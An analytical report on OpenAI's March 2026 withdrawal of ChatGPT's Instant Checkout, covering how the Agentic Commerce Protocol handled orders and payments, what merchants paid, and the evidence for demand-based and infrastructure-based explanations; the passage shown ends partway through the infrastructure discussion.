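# Why OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout: the competing explanations

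## What Instant Checkout was and how OpenAI withdrew it

Instant Checkout was a ChatGPT feature that let people in the United States buy a product without leaving the conversation. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2025 with sellers on the online marketplace Etsy, and said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online stores, would follow soon. Walmart, the largest retailer in the United States, agreed to join two weeks later. OpenAI withdrew the feature in March 2026. ChatGPT still recommends products, but shoppers once again usually pay on the merchant's own website.

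Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, explained on launch day that the older arrangement worked much like a Google search. ChatGPT suggested products and linked to the merchants' sites, where the user completed the purchase. Instant Checkout moved the purchase into the chat. OpenAI had a commercial reason for the change, since many of its 700 million weekly users paid it nothing and it could now collect a fee from the merchant on each sale.

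OpenAI called this a first step toward agentic commerce, meaning shopping in which an AI system finds products for a person and carries out some or all of the purchase. Companies have used the term loosely. OpenAI's launch post, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), applied it to a chatbot that helps people buy as well as choose. Walmart (2025) applied it to AI that anticipates what customers need, a definition that would include a good recommendation system. Others thought it was too early to call the feature agentic. The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* pointed out that a person still found the product and clicked the button. The research firm Forrester argued similarly in *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* that agentic processes, strictly speaking, require more autonomy than this.

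Every sale through Instant Checkout was a confirmed purchase, meaning the buyer reviewed and approved it before the agent paid. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout without an option for delegated purchases, in which the agent buys within limits the person set earlier and does not ask again.

### One purchase, step by step

When a shopper asked ChatGPT for a product, such as "the best running shoes under $100" in OpenAI's example, it showed options from across the web. OpenAI said that it ranked these by relevance alone, took no money for placement and gave no preference to items with Instant Checkout. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each merchant had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller. A merchant that hadn't enabled Instant Checkout could therefore rank below a participating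 competitor for the same product.

If the merchant took part, the shopper saw a "Buy" button. Pressing it opened a checkout inside the chat, where the shopper confirmed the order, delivery address and payment method. ChatGPT subscribers could use the card OpenAI had on file. Everyone else entered a card or chose an express option such as Link, from the payments company Stripe.

The checkout appeared in ChatGPT but ran on the merchant's computers. ChatGPT and the merchant exchanged data through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI and Stripe developed together and published on launch day. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Agentic Commerce*, describes the sequence. The merchant first supplied a product feed, a regularly refreshed file of descriptions, prices and stock. When the shopper decided to buy, ChatGPT sent the merchant's server a request to open a checkout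 session for the item. Once the server had an address, it calculated the tax and delivery options and returned a total for ChatGPT to display. In one of the documentation's examples, a $3.00 item with 30 cents in tax and $1.00 standard delivery comes to $4.30. If the shopper switches to express delivery, which costs $5.00, ChatGPT sends an update and the merchant's server returns a new total of $8.30.

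Next came payment. ChatGPT had to start a card payment without exposing the shopper's card details, so the designers used a payment token, a restricted substitute for those details. OpenAI asked the merchant's payment processor, the firm that handles its card payments, for a token with a maximum amount and an expiry date based on what the shopper had chosen. The processor returned the token, ChatGPT passed it to the merchant, and the merchant charged it. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* permits one named merchant to make a single charge of up to $100, for one checkout session, before the end of 2025. Stripe supplied the first such tokens and tied each to a specific merchant and cart total, so a stolen token would have been of little use in any other shop.

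The merchant ran its own fraud checks and could still decline the order. It reported its decision to ChatGPT, which showed the shopper a confirmation or a refusal. If it accepted, the merchant charged the payment, shipped the shoes, remitted the sales tax and handled returns, as in any other sale. Its system also sent ChatGPT updates on the order's status.

All this made the seller, not OpenAI, the merchant of record, which is the business that legally makes the sale, takes the payment and is responsible for refunds and disputes. The seller's name appeared on the shopper's card statement. If the shopper disputed the payment, the seller had to handle the chargeback, a reversal of the card payment that is usually at the merchant's expense. OpenAI presented the arrangement as leaving merchants in full control of their customer relationships. That was true in the legal sense, but the shopper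 could complete the whole purchase without seeing the merchant's store.

Instant Checkout also sold only one item per order. OpenAI said at launch that it would add multi-item carts next, but in late March 2026 *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026) still listed multi-item baskets and linked loyalty memberships among the things that Google offered and OpenAI had not fully delivered. ACP, the underlying standard, accepts a list of items in a checkout session, so the one-item limit was specific to Instant Checkout. However, ACP allowed only one delivery address and one delivery option per session.

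### What merchants paid

At launch, OpenAI said only that merchants would pay "a small fee" on completed purchases and that shoppers would pay nothing extra. In January 2026, the technology news site The Information, citing a Shopify spokesperson, reported that Shopify's merchants would pay OpenAI 4% of each sale, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. OpenAI confirmed the figure to Forrester.

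The 4% came on top of what these merchants already paid. Shopify required them to use its own payment service for sales in ChatGPT, and that service commonly costs 2.9% plus 30 cents, as Forrester noted in *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*. On a $50 order, OpenAI would take $2.00 and Shopify $1.75, a total of 7.5%. Forrester left open whether merchants outside Shopify would face the same charge.

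Forrester put the combined cost at about half of Amazon's cut. The payments consultant Chris Jones, in an interview with Constantinescu (2026), also compared the 4% with the 10% to 15% that marketplaces such as Amazon, eBay and Etsy typically take. He thought merchants should judge it against the cost of winning a customer, because ChatGPT would send them people who had already decided to buy. This argument holds only if ChatGPT did send such buyers, and whether it did soon became the main point in dispute.

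Shopify's merchants could also easily avoid the fee. According to InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026), they could switch off direct sales on any AI platform, and their products would still appear in its answers with links to their own sites.

### From launch to withdrawal

On 29 September 2025, Instant Checkout was live only for Etsy's US sellers. On 14 October Walmart announced that its customers, and members of its warehouse chain Sam's Club, would "soon" be able to buy through it. In the same month OpenAI gave merchants a second way to reach ChatGPT users by releasing tools for building ChatGPT apps, merchants' own programs that run inside ChatGPT. Target, Instacart and DoorDash had announced or launched apps by the end of the year.

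Shopify tested Instant Checkout in a pilot and planned to open direct selling to most of its merchants on 26 January 2026, but only a small number ever went live.

The withdrawal became public on 4 March. At an investor conference that day, Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of its AI products, called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time" and said that Walmart's own shopping assistant, Sparky, would move into ChatGPT. That evening, Ann Gehan and Sri Muppidi of The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back its shopping plans. Forrester, in *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, also dates the feature's removal to 4 March and says that OpenAI removed it quietly.

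Much of what people have since written about OpenAI's motives comes from the article by Gehan and Muppidi, so its sources matter. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Information that checkout would now take place in apps that plug into ChatGPT. The reporters described the reasons as "unclear" and cited one unnamed person familiar with the project, who said OpenAI staff had realized that users were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

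Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) and Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* later repeated that remark. Both credit it to The Information, so neither adds independent evidence about what OpenAI's staff believed. Retail Systems also wrote that adoption by sellers had been minimal "by the company's own admission", but the evidence it gave was a remark by Shopify's president, not an admission by OpenAI.

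OpenAI first explained the change more fully in a statement that Digital Commerce 360 (2026) published on 6 March. The company said it was giving priority to search and product discovery, and that "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps, where purchases can happen more seamlessly". Discovery means searching for, comparing and choosing products before paying. Around 11 March, a spokesperson added that the new approach would give merchants greater control, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*.

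OpenAI gave its most direct account of the withdrawal on 24 March, in the post *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It wrote that Instant Checkout had at first given less "flexibility" than the company wanted, and that merchants would now use their own checkouts while OpenAI worked on discovery.

OpenAI evidently meant "flexibility" for merchants, because the sentence before it in the post is about giving them options for how they turn shoppers into customers. But OpenAI did not say why merchants would want it. They might have wanted it because the checkout lacked features that a store needs, such as a cart or a loyalty program, or because they preferred to run the checkout themselves, however good OpenAI's became.

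OpenAI also did not say in any of these statements that shoppers had declined to buy. It came closest when it told CNBC, according to Mishra's summary, that it was concentrating on search and discovery, where it had seen early user adoption. One can read that as a tactful way of saying that few users had adopted the checkout. But a company has good reason to describe a retreat in terms of what its partners wanted, so OpenAI's silence about demand is weak evidence either way. OpenAI's statements were about merchants, and the only source in the public record who spoke about shoppers was anonymous.

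### What replaced it

OpenAI kept and expanded ChatGPT's product recommendations. From late March, users could browse products visually, upload a picture to find similar items, and compare prices, reviews and features side by side. OpenAI had introduced ACP to carry orders and payments, and now extended it to carry merchants' catalogs and promotions into ChatGPT, which became its main purpose. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had already connected to ACP for this purpose.

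Payment moved to two places. For Shopify merchants, it moved to their own online stores, which open in a browser window within the ChatGPT mobile app or in a separate tab on a computer. Shopify caused some confusion by emailing merchants on 11 March that buyers would soon "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reported the clarification that no purchase would go through Instant Checkout. A shopper using the in-app browser may never leave the ChatGPT app, but the page, the brand and the checkout are the merchant's. OpenAI's help page *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* now says that users check out on the merchant's online store.

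Some of Instant Checkout's functions also moved to ChatGPT apps. Walmart's app, which launched in web browsers on 24 March, lets customers link their Walmart accounts, use its loyalty program and pay through Walmart's own system. Sephora launched an app with loyalty rewards and planned to add checkout later, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The Instacart and Lowe's apps send buyers to the companies' websites to pay. OpenAI's phrase about Instant Checkout "moving to Apps" therefore somewhat overstates the change, because buyers still had to leave many of the apps to pay, and Shopify had no plans to build one.

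Most shopping in ChatGPT after March 2026 was not agentic commerce as defined above, because ChatGPT found the product but the shopper paid on the merchant's site, so the AI system carried out no part of the purchase. OpenAI returned to payments in November 2026, when *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet that lets AI agents pay on a user's behalf.

### Three explanations

Analysts and merchants have explained the withdrawal in three ways. The demand explanation is that people liked to research products in ChatGPT but did not want to buy there. Etsy and Walmart both reported weak sales, which fits this explanation. The infrastructure explanation is that the systems behind the feature could not yet handle stock, tax, carts and delivery well enough for merchants to sell through it at scale. The control explanation is that merchants were happy for ChatGPT to find them customers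 but wanted to make the sale themselves.

These explanations can all be true, and they are hard to distinguish because each could have produced the evidence for the others. A checkout that sells one item at a time will put off shoppers, and their absence will then look like a lack of demand. If merchants withhold their products, shoppers have little to buy. A retailer that sees few sales has less reason to repair its systems or accept OpenAI as an intermediary with its customers.

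## The demand explanation: shoppers researched in ChatGPT but did not buy

The demand explanation runs in four steps:

1. Many people used ChatGPT to research products.
2. Few of them bought anything through Instant Checkout.
3. People who research products in a chatbot but rarely buy there do not much want to buy there.
4. Demand for buying through a chatbot is therefore weaker than its promoters assumed.

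The demand explanation depends on inferring from rare purchases that shoppers had little desire to buy, but its supporters rarely stated that inference. A faulty checkout can also make purchases rare, even when shoppers want the goods.

### Who held it, and how firmly

The research firm EMARKETER drew the broadest conclusion in *How payment providers should react to OpenAI’s Instant Checkout walkback*. It inferred from OpenAI's retreat that consumers were adopting conversational and agentic commerce more slowly than AI and payment companies had expected. It added that 64% of consumers now use AI tools to discover products, so the new arrangement matched what people already did. That figure comes from The Rank Collective, which helps brands appear in AI-generated answers and so has an interest in a high number.

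EMARKETER inferred weak demand from the withdrawal. This is a fair guess, since companies seldom remove features that sell well, but using weak demand to explain the withdrawal is circular without other evidence that demand was weak. EMARKETER did not think shoppers had permanently rejected checkout inside a chat, and suggested that Perplexity, a rival AI search company, might still build the first widely adopted version.

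Forrester was more cautious. It called buying in answer engines, its term for services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, "unproven", and said it was too soon to know what checkout there would look like in the long run. It also thought OpenAI had given up early. In a later post, Forrester wrote that Instant Checkout "isn't dead forever" and might return in a partnership with Amazon. Its position that demand had not appeared yet is much weaker than a claim that demand does not exist. The payments consultant Chris Jones went further than Forrester and held that the demand was real.

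### How much research there was

Only a minority of people even researched products in ChatGPT. In a December 2025 Forrester survey of American adults who use the internet, 35% of Generation Z, 32% of millennials and 23% of Generation X had searched for products in ChatGPT during the previous month. Among older people, the share was below 10%.

Records of what people did show even lower numbers. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, a study of 973 online stores, cites an estimate that only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products a person could buy. In the study's own data, which end in early August 2025, ChatGPT supplied less than 0.2% of the stores' visits, and Google's unpaid search results supplied about 200 times as many.

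Even a small share of ChatGPT's traffic is a lot of people, so the claim that many people researched products there still holds. But a low sales total is hard to interpret, because only a small number of Shopify's merchants ever had a "Buy" button. Instant Checkout would have produced few orders even if everyone who saw the button had been happy to press it. Determining whether shoppers were unwilling requires the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who complete a purchase, and Walmart is the merchant that disclosed something about it.

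### What Walmart compared

Walmart began offering about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout in November 2025 (Albu, 2026, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*). On 18 March 2026, WIRED published an interview in which Walmart's Daniel Danker said that the conversion rate inside the chat was about one third of the rate when shoppers had to click through to Walmart's website.

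Walmart's result may not have come from a controlled test of the checkout, although many people read it that way. MarTech's *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website* concluded that moving the checkout into the AI interface "reduced conversion rates by about 66%", as though Walmart had changed only the checkout. Modern Retail's wording implies that Walmart compared two sets of products, those it sold inside the chatbot and those that required clicking out. Neither article mentions that Walmart assigned shoppers at random to one checkout or the other, and nor does PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped*, which retells the interview at length.

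The selection was also a tiny part of Walmart's range, which Danker put at about half a billion items in his talk to investors on 4 March, transcribed in Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026). Instant Checkout therefore covered roughly one item in 2,500. None of these accounts explains how Walmart chose the items, and none gives the two conversion rates or the number of orders behind them.

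### What a threefold gap could mean

Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT shows 1,000 shoppers a product with a "Buy" button and 1% of them buy it, while another 1,000 shoppers reach a product page on the retailer's own site and 3% buy. At $40 an order, the retailer earns $400 from 10 orders in the chat and $1,200 from 30 orders on its site. It would have good reason to prefer its site, but several different situations would produce the same numbers of orders.

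Shoppers in the chat and on the retailer's site might be looking at different products. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people shop on the site. Half of them look at products that sell easily, and 5% of that half buy. The other half look at slow sellers, and 1% buy. The site gets 25 orders plus 5, for a total of 30. If all 1,000 shoppers in the chat look at slow sellers and 1% buy, the chat gets only 10 orders, even though the checkout has made no difference.

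The retailer might also have calculated conversion rates differently for its website and for the chat. People who click a link are more likely to buy than people who only see the product. Suppose ChatGPT shows 1,000 people a product with a link, 333 of them click, and 10 buy. The conversion rate is 3% of those who clicked but 1% of those who saw the product. A retailer that counted clicks for its website and views for the chat would find a threefold gap even if shoppers behaved identically in both. The published accounts of Danker's figure do not define the rates precisely enough to rule this out.

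The one-item limit may also have sent some purchases elsewhere. If 30 shoppers in the chat wanted a product, but 20 of them already had a cart in the retailer's app and added it there, the retailer would record 20 failures in ChatGPT while making 20 sales elsewhere. Alternatively, those 20 might have hesitated because the button was new to them, and would have pressed it the third or fourth time they saw it. Walmart's trial ran for less than five months, which is not long for a habit to form.

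The demand explanation accounts for the gap only if the 20 missing buyers would have refused to pay inside a chatbot however well it worked. Walmart could have ruled out differences in products, shoppers and counting by showing everyone the same product, randomly giving each shopper a checkout button or a link, and counting both groups from the moment they saw it. But this test could not have separated a dislike of single-item orders from a dislike of paying in chat unless OpenAI had also supplied the multi-item cart it promised at launch.

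### Danker's five boxes

Danker himself blamed the one-item limit. He told WIRED that customers feared they would receive five boxes instead of one if they checked out after every item. Many already had things in their Walmart cart and did not want to pay for one more item separately. On this account, shoppers turned the feature down because its ordering process was badly designed.

What people bought gives him some support. PPC Land reports that the best sellers were vitamin and protein supplements, often bought after a conversation about GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, and that other successful products tended to cost enough to avoid extra shipping or small-basket fees. Automotive goods, beauty, home management, hardware and tools made up more than half of the orders. Danker told investors that people mostly use the search box in Walmart's own app to shop for the week's groceries, such as bananas,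 bread, milk and eggs. A tub of protein powder makes more sense as a single-item order than a carton of milk. If distrust of the chatbot had been the main obstacle, shoppers would probably have tried it on cheap items first, but the fees seem to have pushed them toward more expensive ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of orders may simply reflect which 200,000 products Walmart offered.

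Danker's explanation calls for caution for two reasons. He gave it just as Walmart was about to replace Instant Checkout with Sparky, whose main improvement was a shared cart, so he had an interest in blaming the missing cart. He also told WIRED that ChatGPT was bringing Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, partly because heavy ChatGPT users tend not to be typical Walmart customers. New customers have no half-filled cart at Walmart. Danker did not say how many of the shoppers were new, but the more there were, the less existing carts can explain why people did not buy.

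### Etsy's low sales

The one-item limit explains Etsy's result less well than Walmart's. An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout had not brought a large volume of sales, although millions of Etsy's items were available through it. Etsy's sellers generally ship their own goods, so a customer who buys from five of them expects five boxes anyway. People also often go to Etsy for one particular thing, such as a vase or a keychain. The limit should therefore have hurt Etsy less than it hurt Walmart.

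This is probably the best merchant evidence for the demand explanation, but Etsy published no numbers, so nobody can say whether it suffered less. "Not a large volume" could mean a poor conversion rate, or a good one among very few shoppers. The spokesperson called ChatGPT a nascent channel and was not surprised that people weren't clamoring to buy there. Etsy valued the visitors ChatGPT's recommendations sent to its own site and was planning a ChatGPT app.

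### What people told surveys

A Forrester survey seems to support the demand explanation more directly. In March 2026, Forrester asked regular users of answer engines in the United States, Britain and Canada what they used them for. The two most common uses were asking general questions and researching products, and the least common was completing a purchase.

But the British and Canadian respondents had no access to Instant Checkout, and American users could buy from only a few merchants. Purchasing would therefore have come last in the survey whether people disliked the idea or had never had the chance to try it. The respondents also belonged to an online community that Forrester maintains for market research, so they may not resemble the wider public.

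Both of Forrester's surveys recorded what people said they had done, not what they would be willing to do. Asking about willingness directly could also mislead, because a person who says they would buy shoes from a chatbot risks no money by saying so, and a person who says they wouldn't may be picturing something worse than the real product. Such answers are most reliable for familiar purchases, and in early 2026 very few people had ever bought anything in a chat.

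### Shoppers who left the chat to buy

Another way to test the demand explanation is to track shoppers who found a product in ChatGPT and then went to the merchant's own site. If they seldom bought there either, they were mostly browsing, and the location of the checkout button had little to do with why they didn't use Instant Checkout.

*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* provides the most careful measurement. Between February and early August 2025, just before Instant Checkout launched, ChatGPT sent the 973 stores about 4.1 million visits, and some 44,000 of them (1.1%) led to purchases. After adjusting for store, device and month, the study found that visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, while visitors from paid social media ads were 53% less likely. The difference from search was not statistically significant in several of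 the study's checks. ChatGPT's visitors also bought more often as the year went on, which the researchers tentatively attribute to people becoming more skilled at using chatbots. This trend is a reason not to treat results from the first few months of a new checkout as final.

Other estimates are much more favorable to ChatGPT. Modern Retail (2025) cited Similarweb, a web analytics firm, which put conversion at 11.4% for visits from ChatGPT and 5.3% for unpaid search. In July 2026, *Retail’s Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported Shopify's finding that shoppers who arrive from AI services convert nearly 50% better than those from unpaid search and spend 14% more per order. By September, orders from AI shopping on Shopify had risen 15-fold, according to *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026). Shopify has an interest in favorable figures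 because it sells merchants tools for AI shopping, and the 15-fold rise could have started from very few orders. The estimates cover different stores at different times, so they don't strictly contradict one another.

On any of these estimates, people who came from ChatGPT did buy things, at rates ranging from slightly worse to much better than those of people who came from a search engine. This counts against the broad form of the demand explanation, that people use chatbots for research and aren't ready to spend. It leaves open a narrower form, that people will buy what ChatGPT finds for them but prefer to pay somewhere else. Clayton Nelson, an executive at the travel company Expedia, told Modern Retail that growing numbers of his customers arrive from AI search and convert well, but want to book with a brand they trust. Expedia has an interest in this view, since it is one of the brands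 that would lose bookings if customers paid elsewhere.

### What the feature offered shoppers

If the narrower form is right and most people did prefer to pay elsewhere, that may be only because Instant Checkout offered them so little benefit. PYMNTS columnist Karen Webster made a similar argument in September in *Agentic Commerce Needs Its Febreze Moment* (2026). Febreze, Procter & Gamble's odor remover, flopped when the company advertised the technology and succeeded once it advertised the reward. Webster thinks agentic commerce has the same problem.

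Her comparison fits how companies presented Instant Checkout. OpenAI promised shoppers that they could go from chat to checkout "in just a few taps", and Walmart promised that they could "simply chat and buy". Both promises describe how the purchase works. A regular Walmart customer already had an address and a card saved with Walmart, so the new checkout saved that customer a page or two but took away the cart and the membership benefits. A customer could turn that down without objecting to buying through a chatbot.

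The Febreze story also shows that poor sales don't prove people do not want a product, since Febreze sold badly at first and then well. But many failed products had no hidden demand that better advertising could have reached. Webster's comparison shows that demand for agentic commerce could exist, but sales would be needed to confirm it.

Webster (2026) also sees a limit to that demand. In *The Pink Skirt Problem*, she describes going online for a blue blazer and buying a pink skirt. She argues that an agent can become very good at finding what a shopper intends to buy but cannot reproduce the accidental finds that drive much of what people buy.

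Danker made a similar distinction when an analyst asked how he knew that customers wanted agents to shop for them. He thought they did "in some circumstances". People would gladly hand over chores such as replacing laundry detergent, but they enjoy choosing clothes or things for the home and would want to keep doing that themselves.

Instant Checkout did not suit browsing or routine purchases very well. It limited each order to one item, which was awkward for shoppers who wanted to browse and buy several things together. Danker was surest that customers wanted their routine purchases made for them, but Instant Checkout required shoppers to approve every purchase, even detergent.

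## The infrastructure explanation: merchants' systems were not ready

Chris Jones, who runs the payments consultancy PSE Consulting, made the fullest case that unfinished technology ended Instant Checkout. He gave his view in a press statement soon after the withdrawal, and at greater length in an article that Constantinescu published on 30 March 2026.

### Jones's argument

Jones argues that for each sale, an AI shopping service needs accurate product data and has to identify the shopper and deal with fraud, tax, liability, loyalty programs and payment. A company can arrange all this for a demonstration, but doing it for millions of merchants with different systems is much harder. Jones therefore reads the pause as a sign of structural constraints, not as evidence that the concept failed.

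Jones also thinks other commentators confused cause and effect. They took merchants' caution about letting agents sell their goods to mean that shoppers weren't interested. Jones calls the friction "a problem of infrastructure, not of appetite" and says merchants held back because they recognized that the systems were not ready.

He considers some of the problems fairly tractable. Payment companies already know how to detect fraud, calculate tax and route payments, and they have good reason to do it for AI shopping too. He expects the rest to take years: tracking the exact size and color of each item, keeping stock levels current, managing shoppers' identities, and connecting the old systems that large merchants run on. In the meantime, he thinks the industry should work on these foundations rather than try to manufacture demand or win over skeptical merchants.

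Jones is right that merchants' hesitation is poor evidence of what shoppers want. But he also makes the separate claim that consumers really want agentic shopping, and his article offers no survey, sales figure or experiment to support it. He could have cited the fact that visitors from ChatGPT do buy on merchants' own websites, which would have supported his claim slightly but would not have shown that they wanted to pay in the chat.

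### Adyen's five constraints

Jones took his list of obstacles from Adyen, a Dutch company that processes payments for large merchants. Adyen named five constraints: product data that machines can't reliably use, old enterprise systems, incompatible protocols, unclear trust and liability, and slow onboarding. Its paper, *Agentic commerce has an infrastructure problem*, drew on conversations with more than 200 large merchants and on work with the companies building AI shopping services. These conversations can show what merchants find difficult, but not how many sales they lose to each difficulty.

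Bad product data causes the simplest failures. The merchant's feed may list a shoe as available in size 10 when the last pair sold an hour ago. The error surfaces only after the shopper presses "Buy" and ChatGPT contacts the merchant's server. Or the feed may list the shoe without separate entries for its sizes, so ChatGPT cannot order a 10. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's retail push highlights AI's data integration hurdle* describes similar errors, such as conflicting "backorder" and "in stock" labels and prices split across systems. Forrester's Emily Pfeiffer told CNBC that data scraped from retailers' websites was often wrong about stock, delivery times and shipping costs, according to Claw Times.

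These problems are common. PayPal's *What merchants really think about agentic commerce* describes a survey in which only about one in five businesses had at least 80% of their catalog in a structured, machine-readable form. Better data would not fix a shortage of popular sizes, however. The average fashion retailer misses 22% of the demand for its faster-selling sizes, according to Style Arcade figures cited by TechRound, and shoppers meet that problem on the retailer's own website as well. Forrester adds that merchants had not set aside stock for ChatGPT, and that some exclusive products appeared there although nobody had intended to sell them that way.

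*Agentic foundations* (Katyal, 2026) describes a different failure in old enterprise systems. At a large retailer's checkout, the store's software passes the order to a tax engine, which passes it to a payment processor. A person clicking from page to page gives each system time to finish, but an agent sends many requests at once. In a hypothetical order for $100 shoes, the store first estimates tax at 6%, so ChatGPT obtains a payment token for up to $106. The tax engine then returns the correct local rate of 8%. The merchant needs $108 but can charge only $106, so it must refuse the order or absorb the difference. This kind of failure should have been rarer in Instant Checkout than in the fully automated shopping Katyal has in mind, because a person still reviewed the total before paying.

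Incompatible protocols mostly prevent orders from starting. ACP connects a merchant to ChatGPT, while Google has its own standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). A shoe seller that supports only UCP has no "Buy" button in ChatGPT. Adyen says that a single transaction may involve five or more standards, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) concluded in October that probably no single protocol will win. This fragmentation may have deterred some merchants from joining Instant Checkout, but it can't explain why shoppers passed over the products of merchants who had joined.

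Fraud systems treat automated visitors as suspicious. According to Sheinfeld (2026), in *Agentic foundations*, a merchant that receives an order through an agent cannot see the shopper's device, internet address or browsing behavior, so an ordinary customer looks risky and the merchant may decline a good order. If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, the complaint fits none of the usual categories of dispute, and card networks had not yet written rules on who pays for such errors. Sheinfeld reports that early agentic services show elevated rates of refunds and chargebacks, but gives no numbers. He also objects to security rules that require a person to approve each payment as it happens, but those rules were no obstacle to Instant Checkout, because a person always approved the payment.

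Onboarding, the work of connecting a merchant to an AI service, is slow because each connection is a separate engineering project, and a merchant cannot sell in the chat until its connection is built. In June, Katyal wrote that each pairing of merchant and platform takes months, and that something breaks whenever a merchant updates its tax engine or a platform changes its queries. He counts at least ten major platforms. Connecting 1,000 merchants to ten platforms one by one takes 10,000 links, whereas connecting them all through a shared layer would take 1,010.

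### How few merchants took part

Before the withdrawal, reporters had already linked OpenAI's difficulties to product data and onboarding. The Information reported that trouble with product data was keeping the checkout from the millions of shops OpenAI had promised, and that OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe were working on ways to standardize the data. According to EMARKETER's summary of this reporting, a Shopify merchant with about $300 million in annual sales had applied to join the test. When its chief executive asked for news, a Shopify representative said the rollout was progressing slowly. This reporting is better evidence than most of what people wrote in March because it came before anyone needed to explain the feature's failure.

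Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference in early March that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*. About a month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that the number was closer to 30 and rising. Finkelstein may have been speaking loosely, since his figure is later but lower. Even 30 merchants would be only 0.003% of the million that OpenAI had said were coming soon.

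But the low count doesn't show that merchants' systems were at fault. Finkelstein blamed the AI companies. TechRound quoted him as saying, "We're just waiting for the agent applications to continue to open the doors," and he expected thousands more merchants to be live within a couple of weeks. The Decoder, summarizing The Information, likewise wrote that OpenAI had to bring in each retailer individually.

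Finkelstein had an obvious interest in blaming someone other than Shopify, but his account is plausible because Shopify's merchants all use its software for their catalogs, stock and checkout. They don't have the mix of old systems that Adyen found in large retailers, although each merchant still writes its own product descriptions and can write them badly. Later in March, as Modern Retail reported, Shopify planned to put its merchants' products into ChatGPT by default, so onboarding merchants one at a time was evidently avoidable. Outdated listings also did less harm under the new arrangement, because buyers who paid on the merchant's own site might waste a click but would see the correct details before ordering.

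This evidence is hard to reconcile with Jones's description of merchants as cautious. The merchant with $300 million in sales had asked to join and was waiting for an answer. Others may well have been cautious, and EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* says that small merchants expected too few sales to justify the work. But the best-documented delay was in admitting merchants who wanted to take part.

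The research firm IDC also blamed structural constraints, but in OpenAI's own business. In *Is there a play for OpenAI in agentic commerce?* (2026), IDC argued that OpenAI could not be a commerce platform or an effective middleman. OpenAI might write the software for a rival to Shopify in months, but it would need years to gather the merchants, product listings and transaction histories. If IDC is right, fixing merchants' systems would not have been enough to save Instant Checkout.

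### The missing sales-tax system

In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was still unsure how to handle sales tax on purchases made through ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI entering its e-commerce era?* (2026). Large online sellers in the United States have to calculate, collect and pay this tax across thousands of local jurisdictions, as The Keyword explains. Established shopping platforms do this automatically, but OpenAI had not built a system for it.

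The gap in handling sales tax probably disrupted few orders. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is having trouble with e-commerce basics like sales tax* (2026) points out that Etsy and Shopify already took care of the tax on goods sold through ChatGPT. The difficulty was in adding more big brands. The Information's Ann Gehan wrote that to do so, OpenAI might have to process more of each transaction itself, including the tax.

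If a shopper in a town with an 8% sales tax bought $100 shoes directly from a brand, the brand might expect OpenAI to collect the $8 while OpenAI expected the brand to do it. Neither would charge the tax, and the state would later demand the money from one of them. OpenAI's terms of service made merchants responsible for the tax, but Shopifreaks argues that many states' marketplace laws override such terms because OpenAI processed the payments and took a cut. Whether OpenAI processed the payments is debatable, since it passed a payment token to the merchant and the merchant charged the card. Still, a company unsure of its tax liability has a good reason to expand slowly.

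EcomCrew reverses the causation and treats the missing tax system as a sign that sales were too low for OpenAI to build one. That could be true, but the missing system is weak evidence of low sales, because Etsy and Shopify would have handled the tax on their merchants' sales at any volume.

That February, OpenAI was still working with a vendor to store card details outside any one payment company, so that it could use processors other than Stripe. Tech Brew wrote that OpenAI would unveil the result by the end of March, but by then it had withdrawn the checkout. The timing suggests that OpenAI still thought it could solve its payment problems only weeks before the withdrawal, although it could have wanted the new storage for other products too.

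### Whether payments and orders actually failed

FStech's *OpenAI Didn't Fail at Checkout… Payments Did* blames payment systems. It argues that AI has become good at helping people decide what to buy, but that an instruction to buy requires further decisions: which processor to use, whether the order is fraudulent, how much tax to add and how to settle the money. The article says existing payment systems are designed for a person moving through a fixed series of pages and work poorly with software that makes decisions as it goes. It proposes payment orchestration, which is software that picks the best processor for each payment and tries another if the first one fails.

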